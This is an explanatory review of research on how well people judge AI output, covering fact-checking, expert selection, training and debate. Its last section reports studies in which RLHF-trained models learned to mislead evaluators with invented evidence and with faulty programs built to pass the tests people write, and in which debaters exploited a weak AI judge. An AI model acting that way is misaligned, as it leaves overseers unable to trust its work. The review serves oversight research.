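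Participants' accuracy rose from 55% unaided to 71% after the conversation, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the chatbot's original answers. The possibility of a £6 bonus made no detectable difference. Accuracy was weakly correlated with numeracy and with skill at judging simple logical arguments, but not with two other reasoning tests. In the fuller statistical models, none of the tests predicted success.

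Those who read both arguments ended at 73% and the others at 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who had read the arguments moved less towards its answer and were right more often, so the arguments did seem to help in those cases. That comparison was exploratory, as the researchers had not committed to it in advance. The same participants also gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because doubting a chatbot that is usually right makes estimates worse on average.

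In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the chatbot was wrong at first. In 20 of them, the chatbot simply switched to the right answer and kept to it. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, combined several pieces of information, or did both. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer. People can therefore catch some errors with little knowledge of the subject. But looking for contradictions would not expose a model that is consistently wrong, and newer models may contradict themselves less.

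The second experiment gave people far better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well enough on a small trial, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions on similar subjects. The freelancers read an answer from the 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes checking it on the web without other AI tools. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

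The guided group scored 73% and the unguided group 74%, so neither beat the 75% they would have scored by always believing GPT-4. Among the first 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and had more freedom over how long to search. Subject experts who reviewed the suggested research questions thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert.

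Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. Someone who finds that three of an answer's four claims are true may become more confident in the whole answer, even if the fourth determines whether it is right. Experts can show this bias too. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) observed it in pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, when AI was introduced into their work.

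Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in this group were about two to three times as spread out as in the others. The AI's answer may have helped the weakest researchers while holding back the strongest, but this is weak evidence because the group had only ten people and was not part of the randomised experiment.

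The experiments cannot show how much better an expert would have done, because neither included a group of experts. In the second experiment, people with professional experience in medicine or law did not score significantly higher, but this was a poor test of expertise. Few participants had such experience, and the analysis covered their results in every subject, including those where their experience was unlikely to help, such as contract law or Lojban for a nurse.

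### Why human knowledge adds less as models improve

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. People working with the assistant outperformed both the assistant alone and people working without it. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the assistant contributed to the gain.

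Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern fits poorly with the explanation that questioning the assistant exposed its errors, because longer conversations should then have led to more correct answers. The researchers suggest that people used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. They conclude that knowledge that people had and the model lacked "likely contributed" to the gain.

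This evidence is indirect, because hard questions could produce the same pattern by leading to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people use. On QuALITY, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, even though the human-AI pairs had done well there too. Human knowledge may therefore explain much, but not all, of the gain on factual questions.

Simple arithmetic shows why such a gain would shrink. Suppose a person overrides the AI on a share k of the questions, those they believe they know, and accepts its answer on the rest. They are right on a fraction h of the questions in that share, and the AI would have been right on a fraction a of them. Compared with always accepting the AI's answer, the person raises accuracy by

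k × (h − a)

If a nurse overrides the AI on 30% of questions and is right on 95% of those, she raises overall accuracy by 10.5 percentage points when the AI would have been right on 60% of the questions she overrides. With the same knowledge, she adds 1.5 points if a newer model would have been right on 90% of them, and lowers accuracy by 0.9 points if it would have been right on 98%.

Domain expertise raises both k and h, so an expert's advantage lasts longer than a newcomer's. The expert's advantage still disappears once the AI is more accurate than she is on the questions where she overrides it. After that, she can improve the result only by overriding more selectively, for example when she has found a specific error rather than whenever her own answer differs. Knowledge the AI can't access, such as what happened on a hospital ward that morning, may stay useful longer.

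A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) fits this account. People and AI working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of those experiments predate today's models, which are better than people at many more tasks.

### What a specialist can rule out

Some questions span several fields, so no single expert can answer them. Yin and colleagues show how to measure an AI's accuracy on these questions using experts who can each say only whether the answer lies in their own field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't heart disease.

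In this procedure, every question has a fixed set of possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist. For each question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organiser has the correct answer; otherwise, the organiser can rule out only that option.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 400 patients, each of whom has a disease of the heart, lungs, kidneys or liver. Each case goes to one of four specialists at random. About 100 cases will reach the right specialist, who confirms that the disease is in their field. In the other 300, the specialist rules out their own field. The organiser then checks how often the AI gave the answer that the specialist ruled out. Suppose it did so in 30 of the 300.

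Those 30 diagnoses are certainly wrong. Each patient has three wrong options, and because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A wrong diagnosis therefore has a one-in-three chance of being caught, so 30 caught errors imply about 90 in total. The AI's estimated accuracy is 210 out of 300, or 70%, although nobody diagnosed any of those 300 patients.

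In general, if each question has K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out option on a fraction q of them, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Here K is 4 and q is 270/300, or 0.9, so the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The 100 cases with a "yes" provide a second estimate, and Yin and colleagues give formulas for combining the two.

Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the answer, so the method needs more cases. The estimate from the 300 rejections has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points if the organiser knew the answer to all 300. Matching the precision of 100 known answers would take about 386 rejections, and this number rises steeply with more options and a weaker AI. With 16 options and an AI accuracy of 20%, it would take 7,100 rejections.

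Yin and colleagues found this weakness in practice when they asked an AI to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. Rejections alone gave an estimate of 11%, with a standard error of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19%. On summaries of medical research, with far more data, the two kinds of label gave 69% and 70%. They also used rejections to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and these beat hand-made designs on three tests. But for each search method, they tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better.

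All these rejections came from existing answer keys, so the experiments test the mathematics rather than the specialists. Specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. In the example with 300 rejections, each correct AI diagnosis that a specialist ruled out would lower the estimate by one percentage point. A specialist who had seen the AI's diagnosis might also hesitate to reject it, which would make the AI look better than it is. Showing specialists only the patient's record would prevent this.

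The random assignment is also essential. Hospitals normally send patients with chest pain to cardiologists, not to liver specialists. If the organiser mostly asked specialists to rule out implausible options, the AI would seldom have chosen those options. It might then give a ruled-out answer in 15 cases instead of 30, and the formula would give an accuracy of 85% instead of 70%.

The method works only when someone can list the possible answers and divide them among people who each know their own part. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can take this form. When a large online service fails, for example, no single engineer may understand the whole system, but the payments engineer can often rule out a fault in payments.

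## Can quick learners be found, and how far does short training take them?

An engineer who can rule out a fault in payments has spent years working with payment systems, but nobody has years of experience in some of the work that AI evaluators do, such as reading an agent's log to decide whether the agent solved a hacking exercise or cheated. Employers have to choose people who haven't yet learned this work and predict how accurate they will be after some training. Occupational psychologists have made similar predictions for decades. More recent experiments show how much a few minutes of training helps people who judge AI output.

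### Teaching a small piece of the job

A trainability test gives applicants a short lesson in one part of the job, then scores their attempt at it. An instructor might spend twenty minutes explaining what cheating looks like in a log, go through three examples, and then give applicants ten new logs to classify. In a work-sample test, applicants attempt the same task without the lesson, so it suits people who already do similar work.

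Robertson and Downs (1989) pooled studies of trainability tests in a meta-analysis. The tests predicted later performance at work, but they predicted success in training better, and their predictions weakened over time. Most of the tests were for manual jobs such as sewing and welding, so the predictions may be stronger or weaker for evaluators. They would probably weaken over time for evaluators too, because a person's results on ten logs after a short lesson are poor evidence of how good they can become with months of practice.

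An applicant can do well on a trainability test because she learned quickly in those twenty minutes or because she started out ahead. An employer could try to separate the two by comparing scores from before and after the lesson, but short tests are too noisy for this. If someone's true accuracy is 70%, her score on a 20-item test has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 14 points, which is more than most people gain from a brief lesson. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 170 items in each test.

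Most employers need people who will be accurate after the training they can provide. The score after the lesson estimates that accuracy directly, so these employers don't need to know the learning rate.

### How well do hiring tests predict performance?

Psychologists measure a hiring test's success with a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's test scores and a later measure of their performance. A test with a coefficient of 0 is useless, and one with a coefficient of 1 predicts performance perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and an employer hires at random from the top-scoring half of applicants, the chance of getting someone who performs better than the average applicant is

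1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the validity coefficient, and the arcsine is in radians. The chance is 50% when r is 0, about 60% when r is 0.3, and about 67% when r is 0.5. So even a decent test leaves the employer with many disappointing hires.

For many years the standard estimates of how well hiring tests predict job performance came from Schmidt and Hunter (1998), who summarised research on many kinds of test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at considerably lower figures in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*.

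| Hiring test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The two sets of estimates differ largely because of a statistical correction. Employers see how well people perform only if they hire them. If they hire only high scorers, those people's scores vary little, and the correlation between test scores and job performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier adjustments were too large, particularly in studies that tested existing employees. Employers had usually hired those employees without using the test under study, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would have.

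Critics reply that the new estimates remove too much of the correction, and that the figure for general ability ignores job complexity, since ability tests predict performance better in complex jobs. Judging AI output is often complex, so 0.31 may be too low for it. The figure for work samples has more support, because *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) had already concluded that these tests predict less well than psychologists had thought.

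If the 2022 figures are right, job knowledge predicts performance better than general ability does. That favours domain experts where relevant knowledge exists, but an employer can't test applicants' knowledge of a job that nobody has done. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) found that ability tests were the best predictor of performance in entry-level jobs, with a coefficient of 0.53. The later criticism probably applies to that figure too. Employers can still use ability tests to choose people for new judging tasks, but the tests will probably improve their choices only modestly.

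### Airport X-ray screeners

Airport screeners' work resembles some AI evaluation. They look through many harmless items for a rare dangerous one, and at busy times have about four seconds per bag. They also learn to read images that mean little to most people.

Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening*, distinguish between the knowledge and the visual ability that a screener needs. Screeners have to know what explosives look like in an X-ray image, which training can teach. They also have to spot objects that are rotated, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, and the researchers argue that training improves this ability only in part. Their X-Ray Object Recognition Test measures this ability by showing applicants 256 images, half of which contain a gun or a knife, for four seconds each. The test uses only guns and knives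 as threats because people already know their shapes without training.

The researchers compared 101 screeners whom an employer had hired partly on the results of this test with 453 hired without it. Everyone took a second test, which covered all kinds of prohibited items. The screeners chosen with the visual test had about a year of experience, while the others averaged almost ten years. Those chosen with the visual test still did better, both before and after a statistical adjustment for age and experience.

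However, the employer did not assign people to the two groups at random. The screeners chosen with the visual test were on average 14 years younger and mostly men, while the comparison group was mostly women. Everyone in the comparison group had at least two years of experience, so the groups barely overlapped in experience and the adjustment relied on extrapolation. More recent classroom training might also explain part of the difference.

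Airports measure screeners' accuracy on the job by projecting fictional threats into images of real bags and telling the screener about each one afterwards. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of using such gold items to a 1964 observation about using artificial signals to improve the work of radar monitors and factory inspectors. Among 86 screeners over 17 months, scores on the visual test had a correlation of 0.41 with detection at work. But they were already screeners when they took the test, so experience could have raised both their test scores and their detection rates.

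CASRA (2019), the Swiss organisation behind the visual test, claims in its product datasheet that people with strong visual abilities learn faster and generally detect threats 20% better in certification tests. The 2006 comparison partly supports the claim about detection but not the one about faster learning, because it measured each screener only once, after at least a year on the job. The visual test may instead identify people who start at a higher level and can reach a higher one.

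That would be just as useful to an employer, and it would fit the research on students, who differed more in where they started than in how fast they improved. But nobody has identified the equivalent of a screener's visual ability for AI evaluation. The reasoning and numeracy tests that Recchia and colleagues tried did not reliably predict who would do well.

### The Good Judgment Project

The hope of finding superjudges came from research on forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as whether a president would lose power by a certain date. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* recounts that five university-led teams competed at first. After the second year, IARPA continued to fund only the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip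 Tetlock.

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% probability and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters therefore do best when their confidence matches how often they are right.

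In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's success to identifying talented forecasters, training people to reason about probabilities, putting them in teams, grouping the best forecasters together, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms.

To find talent, the project took the top 2% of forecasters after the first year, called them superforecasters, and placed them in elite teams. Some people will always come out on top by luck. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about 11 will get at least nine right, and in the next round those 11 will average about five. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, report that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, rather than falling back as lucky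 guessers would.

This is good evidence of skill, though it doesn't show how much of the skill belonged to the individuals. The superforecasters moved into elite teams at the same time, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share news and question each other. Help from good teammates may have hidden some decline in the luckier members.

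The typical superforecaster was a bright, hard-working amateur who already understood a good deal about world politics. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists political knowledge among the predictors of accuracy, alongside cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Accurate forecasters also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often.

According to Commoncog's *How the superforecasters do it*, the training taught volunteers how to think about probabilities, where to find relevant statistics and how to average professional forecasts, and gave them a list of common biases to read. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that this training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. Someone who would have scored 0.30 without it would score between 0.27 and 0.28 with it. Cognitive ability and practice also improved accuracy,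 largely independently of the training, so an employer could expect to gain from both selecting and training people.

Teamwork seems to have added more. Teams had private discussion boards where members encouraged and corrected each other. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were on average 23% more accurate than people who worked alone. To get the same benefit, an employer would have to let evaluators discuss their answers, but they might then adopt each other's mistakes.

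Satopää and colleagues (2021) later found that training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters all consistently reduced noise, the random scatter in people's judgements. This makes forecasts more accurate, but a developer who copied the project's methods would still have to check separately for errors that follow a pattern.

Volunteers in the forecasting project did about as well as intelligence analysts when both groups used prediction markets, which is remarkable for unpaid amateurs without the analysts' access to secret information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the evidence in 2022, call the popular claim that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than the analysts a misconception. That claim rests on a comparison between the project's best method of combining forecasts and the analysts' prediction market, in which few people traded, so part of the difference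 came from how the forecasts were combined.

The project's questions were also unusually well suited to finding talent. Nearly all had a clear answer within about a year, so the organisers could score everyone and the volunteers could learn from their mistakes. Many questions about AI safety have no clear answer in that time.

Searching for rare talent is expensive too. Suppose an employer wants 20 evaluators from the top 2% and testing one candidate costs $50. The employer would have to test 1,000 people at a cost of $50,000, or $2,500 per evaluator, before any training begins. Spending that much could make sense for debate judges whose verdicts train a major AI system, but probably not for someone who will rate a few hundred summaries.

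### Three practice passages

Forecasting and baggage screening show that selection can work, but neither involves AI output. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether crowd workers could tell if a person or an AI model had written a passage. Each of 780 workers read five passages from stories, local news or recipes. They were right 58% of the time when the AI passages came from GPT-2, a 2019 model by OpenAI, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

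The researchers then gave 1,170 other workers one of three kinds of brief training before the same task with GPT-3.

| Training | What the workers did | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Started straight away | 50% |
| Instructions | Read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and to be wary of relying on grammar, spelling or style | 52% |
| Examples | Guessed who wrote three passages, and saw the answer and an explanation after each | 55% |
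| Comparison | Picked the AI passage from each of three pairs, and saw the answer and an explanation after each | 53% |

Only training with examples produced a statistically significant improvement, and only when the researchers combined all three types of text. This training raised confidence more than accuracy. Untrained workers called about 50% of their answers definite, while workers trained with examples called about 65% definite. This is worrying for employers because confident evaluators may check less.

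Before training, the workers' explanations mostly concerned form, such as spelling and tone, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Some thought spelling mistakes suggested a human writer, while others thought they suggested a machine. After training with examples, the share of reasons that concerned content rose from 25% to 50%. Content was more useful to examine, but the workers rarely found what they needed in it.

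Three practice passages are very little training, so these results can't show what an afternoon of it would achieve. They also can't show whether some workers were quick learners, because each worker saw only five passages. About 3% of people who guess will get all five right, and nobody could tell them apart from people with real talent. Clark and colleagues recommend training with examples for quick crowd work, but suggest that longer projects with qualified, thoroughly trained evaluators may work better.

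### People who use AI to write

Later models write far more fluently than GPT-3, but some people have become very good at recognising AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them by AI models. Five readers who often used AI for writing or editing judged every article, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

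In the opening round of 60 articles, these five caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Four people who did not use AI for writing caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 52%, which is close to guessing. Confidence would have been a poor way to choose between them, because the four were nearly as confident as the successful readers, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4.

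The researchers selected the readers but gave them no training and never told them which articles they had got wrong. One of the five people in a pilot study, who edited AI text every day, turned out to be excellent. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and tested them on five difficult articles. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, where four of the five reached the required 90%.

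So six of ten experienced AI users failed the selection. Experience with AI writing may be helpful or even necessary, but the near-perfect results came from people who had both the experience and a good test score. The procedure is a useful model for employers, because a short test alone would let through too many lucky applicants. Someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, but almost no chance of getting 54 out of 60.

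The later rounds introduced new models and attempts to avoid detection. Four of the five readers kept doing well, but the fifth did not.

| AI articles from | Share caught by the fifth reader | Share caught by the majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to write like a person | 0% | 100% |

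OpenAI's o1-pro often used contractions and slang, which this reader took as signs of a human writer. The reader's explanations had not mentioned formality in the two rounds before o1-pro. An employer who tested this reader only on older models would have seen an excellent record and missed the collapse in the reader's performance on o1-pro.

The five readers' majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles because the readers relied on different clues. One noticed that AI models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another looked for unnatural quotations, and another looked at how the article flowed. Given the readers' individual records, independent errors would have made the majority wrong on about one or two articles. Kohli's AI models, by contrast, often made the same mistakes.

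### Five minutes with AI faces

The readers' study doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of learning, because the readers had learned before it began. Experiments with AI-generated faces come closer to separating the two. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary people and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. The super-recognisers had scored far above average on at least three face tests, none of which involved AI images.

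Some participants in each group received about five minutes of training. They saw AI-generated faces with visible flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or a strange hairline. They then judged ten faces, learned after each whether they were right, and saw the flaws again. In one version of the main task, participants judged whether a single face was real. In another, they saw a real and an AI-generated face side by side and picked the AI one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

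| Group | Training | AI faces caught when shown alone | Sensitivity when shown alone | Correct choices between two faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Ordinary people | Five minutes | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers | None | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers | Five minutes | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |

The share of AI faces caught exaggerates the benefit of training, because trained participants were more willing to call a face fake. Someone who called every face fake would catch all the AI faces. Sensitivity corrects for this by comparing how often people call AI faces fake with how often they call real faces fake. It is 0 for someone who can't tell the difference, and negative for someone who calls real faces fake more often than AI faces.

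Untrained ordinary people tended to judge AI-generated faces as real and real faces as AI-generated. AI-generated faces tend to be close to the average of many faces, which makes them look familiar and therefore real. Five minutes of training corrected this bias, but only brought people up to chance. Untrained super-recognisers did at least as well as trained ordinary people. Only trained super-recognisers were clearly better than chance, so neither selection nor training was enough alone.

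The training helped both groups. Super-recognisers gained somewhat more in both tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger study might find a real difference. On the present evidence, super-recognisers started ahead and mostly stayed ahead, but did not clearly learn faster.

Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained participants as separate samples, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. The trained super-recognisers had slightly lower scores on some of the face tests, which makes it less likely that they did better because they were more talented. Trained people also took nearly twice as long over each face when it was shown alone, so part of the benefit may come from looking longer. The study did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

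An earlier study that Gray and colleagues cite found that super-recognisers, despite their talent with faces, were no better than other people at detecting deepfake videos. So an employer can't assume that a test that finds good judges of one kind of AI output will also find good judges of a closely related kind.

### Feedback, stable cues and practice

These results range from almost no improvement after three practice passages to near-perfect judgement by selected readers. Differences in feedback explain some of this variation. Screeners find out immediately whether they missed a fictional threat. Someone who edits ChatGPT's writing every day knows where each text came from and so sees thousands of labelled examples, while Clark's crowd workers saw three at most.

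Earlier experiments with AI faces, which Gray and colleagues summarise, fit this explanation. Nightingale and Farid (2022) pointed out typical flaws and gave feedback after every face, and accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. Bray and colleagues (2023) tried showing people labelled AI faces, giving them advice, and repeating the advice with reminders, but none of these methods was significantly better than no training. The studies differed in other ways too, so they don't prove that feedback caused the improvement.

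Feedback is useful only if there is something to learn from it. Gray and colleagues describe two attempts to train people to recognise morphed passport photos, which blend the faces of two people. Training worked when the photos still had blurred hair and jawlines, but failed when researchers removed these flaws and taught subtler signs such as smooth skin. Signs that people learn to spot in AI output may also stop working, because the next version of a model may no longer draw people with a single middle tooth or overuse a particular word, whereas a gun will have much the same shape in an X-ray image next year.

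Practice with the AI's own output also matters. One of the five successful readers had never used Claude and focused on words that ChatGPT overuses. This reader caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly accused 30% of the human writers in that round. Three others who hadn't used Claude still caught at least 97%, so broader reading habits can carry over to a new model. Employers can check whether a reader's skill carries over by including output from several models in the test and repeating the test whenever a new model arrives.

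This suggests a trainability test for evaluators in which candidates learn from corrected examples of the actual AI output, then judge new items from a model the lesson did not cover. The lesson would have to be long enough for each person to receive dozens of corrections. Even then, good performance would be weak evidence of how someone would do on a task where errors have no consistent signs.

### Recognising AI is not the same as checking it

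Detecting AI authorship is a different task from judging correctness, since both people and AI systems can write accurate or inaccurate articles. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and their readers mostly relied on vocabulary, sentence structure and other features that have little to do with truth. A proofreader who is good at recognising AI prose may still miss a dangerous factual error, such as a fatal dose of a heart drug.

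The two tasks also differ in how easily trainers can give feedback. Experimenters always know who wrote an article or whether a face is real, so they can give instant, reliable feedback on as many examples as they like. To train people to judge correctness, somebody first has to establish the right answer, which takes an expert when the question is hard. Newcomers can therefore learn to judge answers to hard questions quickly only if experts have already answered enough of them to provide the feedback.

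Wrong answers don't share visible features in the way that AI-generated faces might. A false citation can have the same format as a true one. Short training may work well for types of error that recur, such as doses that contradict a printed guideline. For other errors, an evaluator has to know the fact, look it up, or follow an argument about it.

An AI system that learns from its evaluators' verdicts will also tend to stop showing the signs of error they rely on. Russell and colleagues tested a mild version of this when they paid the five readers for lists of their clues and instructed o1-pro to avoid them. Most of the readers still recognised the articles as AI-written, but they were less confident. Training would probably remove such clues more thoroughly than a single set of written instructions did, and a newcomer who had learned only a handful of warning signs would then have no other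 way to spot errors.

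## Which judges resist persuasive but wrong arguments?

A system trained on a judge's verdicts learns to exploit that judge's blind spots. A person who scores high on an ordinary accuracy test may therefore still be easy to mislead, even if they are an experienced evaluator.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of training a model to earn high ratings from people. One of their models answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve puzzles.

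The researchers recruited 35 freelancers to judge the answers. All were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. The researchers also recruited ten computer science and electronic engineering students who knew the programming language to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

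| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Passages | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

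The programs show how a model can learn to get past people's usual checks. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each puzzle. The trained model then wrote faulty programs that passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although it had never seen those tests. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing. The passage model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself.

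The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Training on true correctness instead of predicted approval produced a model that was more accurate and misled people far less.

Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, which they name as a limitation. The programming students had relevant skills and made fewer mistakes than the readers, but their error rate still rose by 14 percentage points when they judged a model that had learned to pass the kind of test they would write.

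These were small models from 2023. More recent experiments have found similar behaviour with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, training with debate reduced exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

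### What an opponent adds

Unlike Wen's evaluators, a debate judge has someone to point out invented evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this helps, with people as both debaters and judges. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

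The judge had to answer a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge short, verified quotations. The judge could question them and decided when to end the debate. In the consultancy condition, the judge talked to a single person who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less persuasive in 2023, and judges accepted the wrong answer in only 13% of the consultancies where it argued for one.

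Some judges did much better than others. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. The gap might reflect lasting differences in judging skill, but the numbers are small. If the best two judged 18 debates each, someone of average accuracy would have had a 4% chance of getting all 18 right, and among 19 people someone could easily do so by luck. The experiment also had no judges without experience of argument, so it cannot show whether the student debaters' background helped them.

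The judges' mistakes had more to do with attention and patience than with knowledge. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the wrong verdicts the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 33% the judge stopped too early. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Many wrong verdicts had more than one cause.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story with AI debaters. They recruited 30 judges through an annotation company, trained them, and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with other people's and who explained their reasoning well. They deliberately chose judges without using the correct answers, as Irving and Askell had hoped would be possible. The selected judges were right 88% of the time with debate, but the experiment had no comparison group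 of unselected judges, so we can't tell how much the selection contributed.

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, this time with AI models as judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent.

People who have read the stories answer such questions correctly about 90% of the time, so debate brought outsiders close to expert accuracy. But "expertise" here means having read one short story, and a verified quotation can settle many of the disputes. Two later studies used factual claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as debater and consultant. Carro and colleagues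 recruited 507 non-experts for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in those roles.

| Experiment | Judges | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | About 50%, by guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Trained and selected annotators | 60% | 78% | 88% |
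| Rahman and colleagues | People with strong views on COVID-19 | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts | 51% (consultancy group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy in all four, but the judges of factual claims ended up much less accurate than the other judges. The gain that Carro and colleagues report, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant but looks larger than it is, because guessing at random would also have raised accuracy to about 50%. The experiment had no expert judges, and no domain experts had verified the claims.

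### Do the right beliefs protect a judge?

Half of Rahman's judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. The researchers chose them from 650 candidates on the recruitment site Prolific. The two groups were about equally accurate to begin with. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still not know whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

Debate raised accuracy by 7 percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group and rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream group and 5 points for sceptics, though the 5-point advantage was not statistically significant.

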